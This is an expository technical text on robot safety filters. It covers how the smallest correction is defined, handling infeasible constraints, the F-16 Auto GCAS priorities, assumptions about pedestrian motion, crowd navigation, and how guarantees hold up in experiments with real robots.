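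Tests of this shield used a simulated city map where the robot repeated its previous move 30% of the time, as if it had inertia. The shield reduced violations by 98% compared with the one-step shield when its network was trained beforehand, and by 75% when the network learned alongside the policy. Some violations remained because the shield makes unsafe behaviour less likely without forbidding it, and the network's estimates can be wrong. The tests also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. The designer no longer has to model the whole environment, but without that model the shield can't guarantee safety.

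## What counts as the smallest correction

Nearly every filter described so far is claimed to interfere as little as possible, but the claims rely on different measures of interference. A filter can minimize how often it overrides the task policy, how much it changes each command, or how much it disturbs the robot's job and the people around it. A design that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

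When the rolling robot approaches the standing person, the reachability filter intervenes for the shortest time but brakes at full strength. A cautious control barrier function (CBF) filter brakes earlier and more gently, which delays the robot. Gentle braking suits a robot carrying a tray of drinks, but a robot bringing a defibrillator should arrive as soon as it safely can.

Counting overrides doesn't show whether the robot completes its task. In hallway simulations by Kim and colleagues, model predictive shielding passed more than half of all commands unchanged, but the robot never reached its goal.

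### Closest by what measure?

Most filters that adjust commands look for the permitted command closest to the proposed one, and "closest" needs a definition. Suppose a robot can move in any direction and sets its velocity directly, with $u_x$ pointing forwards and $u_y$ to the left. Its task policy proposes $(1, 0)$, straight ahead at 1 m/s. A person stands ahead and to the left, and the filter lets the robot approach them at no more than 0.5 m/s:

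$$0.8\,u_x + 0.6\,u_y \le 0.5.$$

The proposed command would approach at 0.8 m/s, so the filter has to remove 0.3 m/s. It can do so by slowing down, by swerving to the right, or by some mixture of the two. The mixture depends on the weights in the distance that the filter minimises,

$$w_x\,(u_x - 1)^2 + w_y\,u_y^2.$$

| Weights | Filtered command (m/s) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (0.76, −0.18) | some slowing, some swerving |
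| Sideways change weighted nine times | (0.65, −0.03) | mostly slowing |
| Forward change weighted nine times | (0.94, −0.42) | mostly swerving |

Under all three commands, the robot approaches the person at exactly 0.5 m/s, and each command is the smallest correction under its own measure. However, they affect other people differently. Someone walking behind the robot at 1 m/s gains on it by 0.35 m every second if it slows, but by only 0.06 m if it swerves. Someone standing to the right hardly notices the slowing, but if the robot held the swerving command for two seconds, it would end up more than 0.8 m further to the right.

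The effect of equal weights depends on the units of the commands. Many wheeled robots take a forward speed and a turning rate as commands, and there is no natural way to compare metres per second with radians per second. If an engineer switches the turning rate from radians to degrees without changing the weights, the penalty on turning grows by a factor of about 3,300, and a filter that used to steer round people will brake instead.

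### Small now, large later

A filter that minimises each correction separately can make larger corrections overall. Suppose the rolling robot is 2.75 m from the standing person, moving at 1.5 m/s, and its task policy always proposes to hold the current speed. The smallest possible change is no change, so the filter does nothing until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, just over a second later, and then must brake at 2 m/s² for 0.75 s. Braking at 0.5 m/s² from the start would have stopped the robot in the same place after 3 s. Adding up the squared correction over time gives 3 for the late braking and 0.75 for the early braking.

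A correction can also limit which corrections are possible later. A robot that swerves right at 0.42 m/s to get past one person may reach a wall two seconds later, and then the only correction left is to stop.

Looking ahead doesn't automatically solve this. The standard predictive safety filter that Hsu and colleagues describe keeps only the first command of its plan close to the proposed one, and the later commands only have to be safe. From 2.75 m, this filter also lets the robot continue at full speed, because it can leave the current command unchanged and plan to brake hard afterwards. To brake early, the filter has to count changes to the later commands too. Wabersich and colleagues mention that the measure of distance between commands can include future proposed commands, but the filter then needs a forecast of them, as gatekeeper does.

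The CBF limits how fast the margin may shrink, which is a cruder remedy but needs no forecast. Wabersich and colleagues recommend setting it to intervene early and gradually on machines with slow actuators, noisy measurements or strict safety buffers. They note that designers can influence a predictive filter's timing only indirectly, through the cost weights and the horizon length.

Another approach is to change the task policy so that it rarely triggers the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe several *filter-aware* policies. In one project, researchers added the safety value function to a learner's reward, which reduced interventions and helped learning. In another, a self-driving car whose planner took its reachability filter into account swerved gently when a radio-controlled car edged towards it. A delivery robot with such a planner might pass a pedestrian at a greater distance than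 the filter requires, because the pedestrian could step sideways and trigger hard braking.

The filter still determines the final command, so its guarantee is unaffected. But engineers can less easily design the policy and the filter separately, because a policy tuned to one filter may work badly with another. A low count of interventions also becomes harder to interpret, because the robot may lose just as much speed as before, with the policy slowing it in advance and no override recorded.

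### When no command is acceptable

Sometimes there is no smallest correction because no command satisfies every constraint. Suppose a robot is in a narrow corridor between two people who are walking towards each other, and $u$ is its speed along the corridor. The margin for the person in front requires $u \le -1$, so the robot must back away at 1 m/s or faster. The margin for the person behind requires $u \ge 1$. Each barrier is reasonable on its own, but a filter that enforces both constraints has no solution.

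The software must still send something to the motors. A predictive filter can continue with its last workable plan, but that plan is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and two people closing in from both sides may have broken them. A common alternative is to soften the constraints with *slack variables*, which measure how far the command violates each one:

$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\ w_1\xi_1^2 + w_2\xi_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \le -1 + \xi_1, \quad u \ge 1 - \xi_2.$$

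(The program also contains the usual term for staying close to the proposed command, but designers make the slack weights so large that it hardly matters here.) The solution is

$$u = \frac{w_2 - w_1}{w_1 + w_2}.$$

With equal weights, the robot stands still and violates both constraints by 1 m/s. With weights of 3 for the person in front and 1 for the person behind, the robot backs up at 0.5 m/s ($u = -0.5$), which violates the front constraint by 0.5 m/s and the rear one by 1.5 m/s. A violation means that a margin shrinks faster than the barrier condition allows, so the guarantee for that person no longer holds, but a collision doesn't necessarily follow.

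The form of the penalty matters as much as the weights. If the program adds up the violations instead of their squares, weights of 3 and 1 give $u = -1$. The person in front then gets their full margin, and the whole violation of 2 falls on the person behind. With equal weights, every speed between −1 and 1 has the same total penalty, so the proposed command determines which speed is chosen. The robot's dynamics don't favour any of these formulas, and a later section considers whether any of them can be neutral between the two people.

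Squared penalties also permit a small violation even when the robot could have avoided one. If the only constraint is $u \le -1$, the task policy proposes 0, and the slack weight is 100 times the weight on changing the command, the filter sends −0.99. The error is tiny, but the filter is no longer enforcing a hard limit, because it trades violations of the limit against changes to the command.

### How the F-16's designers ranked their aims

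Designers can also rank their aims instead of weighting them. The US Air Force did so for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the filter that rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) lists the system's principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision.

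Avoiding collisions ranks last among the design priorities of Auto GCAS. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also put preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This is because earlier systems only warned the pilot, and their false alarms led pilots to turn them off. Niedober and colleagues report that a business case from 2005–06 found no change in the rate of ground collisions despite many ground warning systems. Pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS, which removes its protection.

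The FAA VAIL Project describes a system that follows "do no harm" by disabling itself if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground.

The developers ran flight tests in 1997 to find out what pilots would regard as interference. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The results fitted a rule based on time instead of height. A recovery counts as a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. The engineers then had to allow for all the errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery within those 1.5 seconds. The recovery is an abrupt roll to wings-level and a pull of 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

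Auto GCAS is therefore minimal only in how often it acts, since it changes the command a lot when it does. Its pilots seem to have wanted it that way. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to build their trust in the system. The pilots also liked that the manoeuvre matched their own training, and that two chevrons on the display move towards each other as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, which would undo some of the benefit.

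The developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record. By July 2018, more than five F-16 pilots had credited it with saving their lives, according to *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018). In a May 2020 post reproduced by Defence Blog, its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, when the system was on more than 600 F-16s. These counts don't include crashes it failed to prevent, so they can't confirm the 98%. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Air Education and Training Command, 2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it.

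The ranking doesn't transfer easily to a robot among pedestrians. In an F-16, the filter protects the life of the same pilot it might annoy, and the pilot can turn it off. With a warehouse robot, the operator would benefit from late braking, but someone else in front of the robot would bear the risk.

### Drivers who feel the corrections

People who are steering may judge a late, hard override differently. Lidard and colleagues tested this in *Safety with Agency* (2025) with 83 volunteers in a realistic car-racing simulator. The drivers raced a BMW round the Silverstone circuit against a slower car, which gave them a reason to overtake. Failure meant leaving the track or hitting the other car.

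The team compared two filters built on the same learned safety value function. The last-resort filter waited until the car reached the edge of the estimated safe set and then handed over completely to a learned fallback policy. The smooth filter chose the action closest to the driver's own that satisfied

$$Q(x,u) \ \ge\ (1-s)\,V(x),$$

where $Q(x,u)$ is the worst margin that will occur if the car takes action $u$ now and the safest possible actions afterwards. This is the discrete-time barrier condition with $V$ as the barrier. A network can learn $Q$ from driving experience, so the filter needs no equations for the car. Training took more than three weeks on one computer.

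Each volunteer drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), and finally for five more minutes without help. They knew only that they might get help in the middle session. Arrows on the screen showed any change the filter made to their steering or pedals.

The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. They were also more satisfied than drivers without a filter, and left the track significantly less often. The two filters did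 not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car.

So when the filters were similarly safe, these drivers preferred frequent small corrections to rarer large ones. The experiment can't show exactly why, because the smooth filter both acted earlier and stayed close to the driver's input, whereas the last-resort filter ignored that input. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback policy wasn't trained to drive smoothly, which may have made the last-resort filter feel worse than necessary. The drivers' own ratings are better evidence that they kept a sense of control than the size of the changes to their input, which the smooth filter is built to minimise. Oh and colleagues also warn that drivers could come to rely on smooth help and stop improving.

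The views of the racing drivers and the test pilots may be consistent, because a hard correction is easier to accept when it is very rare. Auto GCAS hardly ever acts when a pilot is flying normally, while the last-resort filter took over from the drivers for about a fifth of the session.

Both groups were at the controls and could compare what the machine did with what they had asked for. A pedestrian sees only the robot's motion. If the task policy's command would drive the robot at a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s and the filter changes nothing until the last metre, the filter intervenes as rarely as possible, but the pedestrian has probably already jumped out of the way.

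## Assumptions about how people move

A safety filter needs a *motion model*, which describes what people may physically do, such as walk at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, and so limits where they could be a second from now. Even a filter that ignores people's movement has one, because ignoring movement amounts to assuming that everyone stands still. A safety filter doesn't need a *preference model*, which describes what people want from a robot, such as to be served first or to be left alone.

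### How far someone gets while the robot brakes

The rolling robot needs 0.75 s and 0.5625 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the person may approach at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, they can cover 1.2 m in that time. To stop with half a metre to spare, the robot has to start braking at a gap of

$$0.5 + 0.5625 + 1.2 \approx 2.26\ \text{m}.$$

For a robot moving at speed $v$ and a person with top speed $w$, both in m/s, the required gap in metres is $0.5 + v^2/4 + wv/2$. If the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and the person runs at 3 m/s, the gap must be 3.31 m. Solving for $v$ gives the fastest speed the filter can allow at a given gap. Industrial standards use a similar sum, with extra terms for reaction time and measurement error.

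| Assumed top speed of the person | Gap required at 1.5 m/s | Robot's speed limit at a gap of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1.06 m | 2.45 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.26 m | 1.33 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 3.31 m | 0.87 m/s |
| 4.6 m/s | 4.51 m | 0.61 m/s |
| 12.4 m/s | 10.36 m | 0.24 m/s |

The last two speeds come from a review of pedestrian studies presented by IEEE (2022), an engineering association then preparing a standard for self-driving cars. The fastest jaywalker in one study reached 4.6 m/s. The review's maximum for running is 12.4 m/s, about the peak speed of the fastest sprinters in history. Average speeds for people crossing at intersections ranged from 1.5 to 1.93 m/s.

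If a designer assumes that people move at up to 12.4 m/s, the safety guarantee covers practically everyone on foot, but the robot has to creep whenever anyone is within 2 m. Lowering the assumed maximum to 1.6 m/s makes the robot useful, but the guarantee then excludes joggers, children at play and anyone hurrying for a train.

### The person who keeps walking

No starting gap is large enough if the person keeps walking after the robot has stopped, so the robot has to back away or the designer has to change what counts as failure. Backing away works only if the robot can reverse at least as fast as the person walks. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot would need a starting gap of 2.90 m and clear floor behind it for as long as the person follows. If it can reverse at only 1.5 m/s, the person gains 10 cm every second and eventually reaches it.

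The other option is to count contact as a failure only while the robot is moving, which roboticists call *passive safety*. This is sensible because a robot at rest does far less damage than a moving one, but a blind person, or someone carrying a large box, may still walk into a stopped robot or fall over it and get hurt. A robot that stops at the top of a staircase meets the definition, even though someone could trip over it and fall down the stairs.

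If the new definition counts any movement with a person less than 0.5 m away as failure, a stopped robot is not allowed to back away from someone who steps up to it. The designer can instead count only movement towards a person, which lets the robot leave unless someone is also close behind it.

### Worst cases and predictions

In the lecture slides *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, Leung (2024) sorts safety methods by what they assume about other people. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the most cautious, since it guards against every policy another person might follow, including those that respond to the robot's movements. Some methods consider every path the person could take but not how the person might respond to the robot. Others consider only a few behaviours, such as hard braking by another driver.

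Leung warns that overly conservative assumptions make a safety method impractical, and that stakeholders disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. One remedy in the slides is to learn the limits from recordings of people interacting with each other, on the premise that people choose actions that keep them safe. This premise leaves out drunk or distracted people who act unsafely. The remedy also assumes that people behave around robots as they do around other people, which nobody can check using recordings that contain no robots.

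Learned prediction narrows the possibilities further by giving each future position a probability. The robot can then pass closer to someone who will probably turn left, but the guarantee now depends on the prediction. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, addressed the problem of a robot that keeps trusting a prediction after the person has stopped following it. Their robot, a small drone, models a walking person as someone trying to reach a goal by a direct route:

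$$P(u_H \mid x_H) \ \propto\ e^{\beta\, Q(x_H,\,u_H)}.$$

Here $x_H$ is the person's position, $u_H$ is their next step, and $Q$ scores how well that step serves the presumed goal. The model uses this goal only to predict the person's path, and the drone doesn't try to help them reach it.

$\beta$ determines how closely the robot expects the person to follow the model. At zero, every step is equally likely, and at high values the best step is almost certain. Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, which the robot updates by Bayes' rule after every observed step.

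A simplified case shows how quickly this works. Suppose the person can either walk straight on or turn aside, and walking straight on scores 1 higher. With $\beta = 10$, the model gives turning aside a probability of about 0.005%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives 49%. If both values of $\beta$ start out equally likely and the person turns aside, the low value becomes more than 99.9% likely after that single step. It would then take about 14 ordinary steps to bring the two back to even. The robot therefore becomes cautious much faster than it becomes confident again. (The full method considers about ten values of $\beta$ and lets old evidence fade.)

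To test the method, the team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating the confidence made little difference. When they walked round a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include, the updating drone usually kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low $\beta$, and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, nobody could react to the drone, which matches the model's assumption that people don't react.

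The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. The drone accepted plans with an estimated collision risk of up to 1%. Choosing this limit is a value judgement, which Fisac and colleagues leave to designers or operators. The estimate is optimistic because it uses only the riskiest moment of the plan. If a plan has three moments with a 0.9% risk each, the estimate is 0.9%, although the total could be as high as 2.7%. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this.

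Replanning works only if the person departs from the prediction early enough for the robot to respond. If someone walks exactly as predicted and then lunges sideways from a metre away, the robot has no time to lower its confidence estimate for the model. The worst-case calculation accounts for the lunge as long as the person stays within the assumed speed limit, while the predictive model assigns it too low a probability to affect the plan.

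A robot can also act to find out what someone will do, for example by slowing slightly near a crossing to see whether the person has noticed it. If the filter is based on a game whose state includes the robot's current information, it can account for what the robot will learn in the next half second. It may then allow commands that it would have to reject if the robot could learn nothing more. The guarantee covers only the kinds of people in the model, so it may fail for someone who seems to give way and then steps out. A designer can include such misleading behaviour in the worst case, but the robot then learns less from what it observes and has to be more cautious again. A robot that edges forward to see whether someone will yield also pressures them to yield.

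### Rules about reasonable behaviour

Designers of self-driving cars have tried to use rules about responsibility to decide what to assume about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car surrounded by others on a motorway. It cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it, and could avoid such situations only by staying off the road. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is therefore meant to guarantee only that the car will never cause an accident. It is intended as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

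For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ until then, and afterwards brakes at $b$ or harder. $B$ is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

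Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s² and $b = 6$ m/s². If $B$ is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 39 m. If $B$ is 10 m/s², which is the limit under a German regulation according to IEEE's slides, the distance is 50 m. With no limit on $B$, the rear car has to treat the front car as stationary, and the distance rises to 95 m. The proof covers a front car that brakes hard, but not one that hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once.

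Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the parameters. They prove that no collisions occur in their basic road scenarios if everyone follows the rules and stays within the assumed limits. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else's mistake would cause, if it can do so without causing another one.

The same idea appears in *reachable sets* for other road users. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues calculate where other road users could go, excluding any behaviour that would make those users solely responsible for a collision. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian who runs across a motorway, because the pedestrian would be at fault, even if the car's designers know that people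 sometimes do this.

IEEE 2846, a standard for self-driving cars, takes a less legal approach. It requires developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several traffic scenarios, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit, such as a pedestrian's speed, change of direction or response time. The slides show these limits only as symbols, without numbers. A child running into the road meets the definition of reasonably foreseeable, but whether the child is covered depends on the numbers chosen for the limits.

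Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits from recorded driving. The recordings provide some evidence for the limits, though they may not contain the rarest behaviour. IEEE's working group published further guidance on choosing values in 2024. The group also says that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

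These rules are harder to apply to a robot in a corridor. Roads have lanes, signals and rights of way, and drivers have to learn them. Even so, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, observes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. People don't have to learn rules to walk through a hospital lobby, and many of the people there can't move quickly or predictably.

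### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, cautious assumptions can leave a robot with nowhere to go. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe how, when the surroundings become too complex, the planner judges every forward path unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. They argue that poor prediction contributes little to the problem. Suppose four people walk side by side down a corridor towards the robot. Even if the robot knows exactly where each of them would go if it weren't there, it has no free path. A person in its place would keep walking, because someone would turn a shoulder to let them through.

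*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes robots' freezing in crowds partly to uncertainty, since cautious predictions about several people can together block every route. But it acknowledges that even perfect predictions of each person would not be enough without a model of how people and robots cooperate.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their robot, which wore a sun hat so that people would notice it, had to travel 6 m between serving stations. The team completed 488 runs over about three months. One planner predicted each person's path separately, as if nobody would react to the robot. The cooperative planners predicted everyone's paths together with the robot's and gave a low probability to any combination in which two of them came too close, so the most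 likely prediction included people making room for the robot.

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. It often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. A cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also estimated where people were heading was unsafe in 19% of 108. A reactive planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe by design but made no progress at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the cooperative planners consistently failed too.

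A run counted as "unsafe" if the operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, so the percentages are not collision rates. The operator also stayed within a few metres, which probably affected how people behaved. The comparison between planners is still good evidence that cooperation matters, but with an emergency stop in almost one run in five, safety was far from guaranteed.

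A worst-case filter would have done even worse than the reactive planner. The cafeteria robot had a top speed of 0.3 m/s and took half a second to stop. Under the assumption that anyone might approach at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have needed a gap of about 1.4 m to keep half a metre clear. At 0.55 people per square metre, a circle of that radius contains about three people, so the robot could hardly ever have moved at full speed.

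Another assumption about how people move is that they will cooperate with the robot. This fails for people who don't notice the robot, can't step aside or don't want to. One cafeteria customer realised that the robot was turning on the spot to find a way past him, and kept moving to stay in front of it.

*Frozone* (2020) tries to keep the robot moving without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. It identifies the pedestrians who are likely to block the robot, estimates the area where the robot would get stuck, and steers round that area in advance. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and even there it aims only to make freezing less frequent. *Frozone* accepts that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

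The task policy and the filter can use different assumptions. The policy can choose a route assuming that people will make room, while the filter checks only that the robot can still stop if they don't. This works best for robots that move slowly and brake hard. At 0.3 m/s, the rolling robot stops in 0.15 s, so it needs a gap of 0.76 m from someone walking at 1.6 m/s and 0.97 m from someone running at 3 m/s. Including runners in the guarantee therefore adds about 20 cm to the gap at that speed, compared with more than a metre at full speed. But if the policy wrongly assumes that people will make room, the robot will stop in front of those who find it hardest to walk round it.

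## How well the guarantees hold on real robots

A safety proof assumes limits on how people move, and also that the robot follows its model, its sensors are accurate, and its computer finds an acceptable command in time. The table shows what happens to the rolling robot if only one of these last three assumptions fails. In each case, the robot approaches a person at 1.5 m/s, and the filter brakes at full strength as soon as the gap appears to be 1.0625 m or less, which should leave a gap of exactly 0.5 m.

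| Assumption | Example of a failure | Gap after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dynamics | The brakes deliver 1.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | 0.44 m |
| Bounded disturbance | The person walks forward at 0.5 m/s instead of standing still | 0.13 m |
| Accurate perception | The camera places the person 0.2 m too far away | 0.30 m |
| Fast enough control | The command reaches the brakes 0.2 s late | 0.20 m |
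| Safe starting state | The person steps out of a doorway 0.9 m ahead | 0.34 m |
| Solvable optimisation | A second person approaches from behind, and no command satisfies both constraints | Depends on what the software does next |

The camera error and the late command together use up the whole half metre, so the robot touches the person just as it stops. Engineers can allow for each error with a larger margin, but only if they know how large the error can get. Four groups tested filters on real robots in 2025 and 2026, and their results give some idea of how large these errors get, although none used a person as the obstacle.

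### Robots that do not follow commands exactly

Filters for complicated machines usually rely on a simplified model. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall with 33 joints. The filter chooses joint speeds as if the joints followed them exactly, and a second controller calculates the motor torques. In practice the joints lag behind, partly because the controller's model is wrong. The model gives the robot a mass of 96 kg, but the robot weighed 102 kg on a scale.

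An *input-to-state safe* CBF allows for such errors by adding a term to the barrier condition:

$$\nabla h \cdot u \ \ge\ -\alpha h + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\lVert \nabla h\rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is the commanded joint speeds, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and the designer chooses $\varepsilon$. Suppose the actual speeds differ from the commanded ones by at most $D$. The error can then lower $\dot h$ by at most $\lVert\nabla h\rVert D$. The extra term offsets all of this except at most $\varepsilon D^2/4$, so

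$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\alpha h - \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon D^2.$$

A robot that starts inside the safe set can therefore leave it, but $h$ can never fall below $-\varepsilon D^2/(4\alpha)$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ reduces the largest possible violation.

Suppose the rolling robot's filter could set its speed directly, with $\alpha = 1$ per second, but the robot always moved towards the person 0.2 m/s faster than commanded. An ordinary CBF filter would let it come to rest 0.2 m inside the half-metre limit. With $1/\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 m/s, it would stop 0.1 m inside, and with 0.2 m/s it would stop at the limit. But with that higher setting, a robot with accurate motors would stop 0.2 m short of the limit.

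The size of the violation depends on $D$, which is unknown on a real humanoid. Lee and colleagues therefore follow a practical guideline, which is to start with low values of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ and raise them until the robot performs well enough. An operator with a virtual-reality headset then used TOCABI to move paper cups past a small box, which the robot's software located from printed markers. The software represented the robot's hand and the box as spheres. With $\varepsilon$ at 30, the operator steered the hand towards the box four times, and the filter kept the spheres apart every time. With $\varepsilon$ at 50, the spheres overlapped in all three attempts, by up to 8 cm. (The sphere around the box was larger than the box, so an overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the hand hit it.)

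The proof covers both settings because it guarantees only that any violation will be limited. Only the experiment showed that 30 was low enough for this task, and a heavier load or a faster operator might require a lower value. Very cautious settings also keep the hand further from things it may need to reach.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues made the robot's limbs 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed and directed its hands along paths that would hit its torso. An ordinary CBF filter prevented about half of the collisions. The input-to-state safe version prevented all of them at low values of $\alpha$, but collisions returned when $\alpha$ was 35 or more because the commands began to jitter near the boundary. On the real robot, the filter ran 2,000 times a second and always found a solution, which the team attributes to the many spare joints in the upper body.

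### Protecting a whole arm

A robot's elbow can hurt someone while its hand is well out of the way. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, built a filter that protects the entire surface of a seven-joint Franka arm. It divides a 2 m cube around the arm into a million cells, marks each one as free or occupied, and solves Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ in free space, with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{ on every obstacle surface.}$$

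The solution, called a *Poisson safety function*, resembles the temperature in an evenly heated room where every obstacle is held at zero degrees. It is smooth, zero at the obstacles' surfaces and positive elsewhere. One function therefore covers any number of obstacles of any shape, and the gradient that the quadratic program needs always exists.

The filter can't check infinitely many points on the arm, so it checks 30, spaced so that every point on the surface is within 10 cm of one of them. It also treats every obstacle as 10 cm larger in all directions. If all 30 points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays outside the real ones. A 5 cm spacing leaves the arm more room but needs 121 points. With a spacing of 20 cm or more, the enlarged obstacles filled so much of the workspace that the filter's optimization program sometimes had no solution.

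In the tests with moving obstacles, the Franka arm's task was to hold its position while someone steered a second robot arm with a ball attached into its space, either remotely or by hand. The Franka arm moved out of the way, and the safety function stayed positive at every checked point in the runs shown. Wilkinson and colleagues don't report how many runs they made. Among stationary obstacles, the arm also made more than 25 trips between two points in under four minutes, which they take as evidence that the filter isn't too cautious. They don't report how long the same trips take without the filter.

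The computation was fast, taking about 2 ms to solve Poisson's equation and about 3 ms to solve the quadratic program, and the filter sent 50 to 100 commands a second. But the filter got the second arm's exact position from joint sensors, which a person doesn't have. The proof also assumes a limit on the obstacle's speed and a controller that follows the commanded speeds accurately. Even when these conditions hold, an arm with a fixed base can't move that base away from an approaching person.

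### Finding the obstacle in time

In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids*, Bena, Bahati and colleagues (2025) located obstacles with a camera hung above the robot. Software tracked objects that a user had selected in the image and estimated their speed from one frame to the next. The filter planned ahead assuming the objects would keep moving at that speed. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, and a desktop computer did the calculations.

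With this equipment, a Unitree G1 humanoid carrying a long load and a four-legged Unitree Go2 both avoided an incoming dodgeball. They turned while stepping aside, so they didn't have to move as far. In another test, an operator steered the humanoid through a narrow passage for 100 seconds. The filter turned the robot sideways so that it could fit through. A filter that treated the robot as a circle would have left it stuck, because the circle would have been too wide for the gap.

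Bena and colleagues show one representative ball test for each robot and report that the results were repeatable. They say they can't formally guarantee safety in changing surroundings because nobody knows how these will move. They write that the safety function stayed positive for "the preponderance" of the run in the passage, which suggests short exceptions, although they state in the plot's caption that safety was maintained.

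The filter planned 100 times a second, but each new safety function took 20 to 100 ms to compute. In 100 ms, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm. The prediction accounts for this movement if they keep walking in the same direction, but not if they turn.

A humanoid at work can't count on an overhead camera. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) relied on the camera in a G1's head. Under remote control, the robot had to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches with a tool on its wrist while keeping the tool at least 5 cm from the other. Before each set of attempts, the robot stood still while the camera recorded about 900 frames. The team marked the relevant parts of the image by hand, and software fitted a box of preset size around each switch.

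The operator deliberately steered towards the wrong switch in each of 12 attempts, but the tool never touched it. Ten attempts succeeded, and in the other two the tool couldn't reach the chosen switch from where the robot stood. The filter changed 8% of commands at one standing position and 27% at another, closer to the wall. The switches carried no current, and Liu and colleagues say the study provides no evidence for work on live equipment.

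The commanded tool position never came closer than 50.00 mm to the box around the wrong switch, and the measured position came within 49.04 mm. The 5 cm margin was therefore more than enough to cover the arm's lag. Both distances are measured to the fitted box, so they wouldn't show whether the box itself was in the wrong place. In a separate simulation, the team rotated a panel of buttons by 5° without updating the map, and the robot missed its button but didn't touch a wrong one.

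A map made before the robot starts work may be good enough for switches on a wall, but a map of people has to be updated continuously. If the software fails to detect someone, the filter has no constraint for that person, and detectors may miss some people more often than others. Some suppliers try to improve detection by combining the robot's sensors with others mounted around the room. According to Mint, Fort Robotics sells controllers and software that do this. Extra sensors can reveal a person round a corner, but their data also has to arrive in time.

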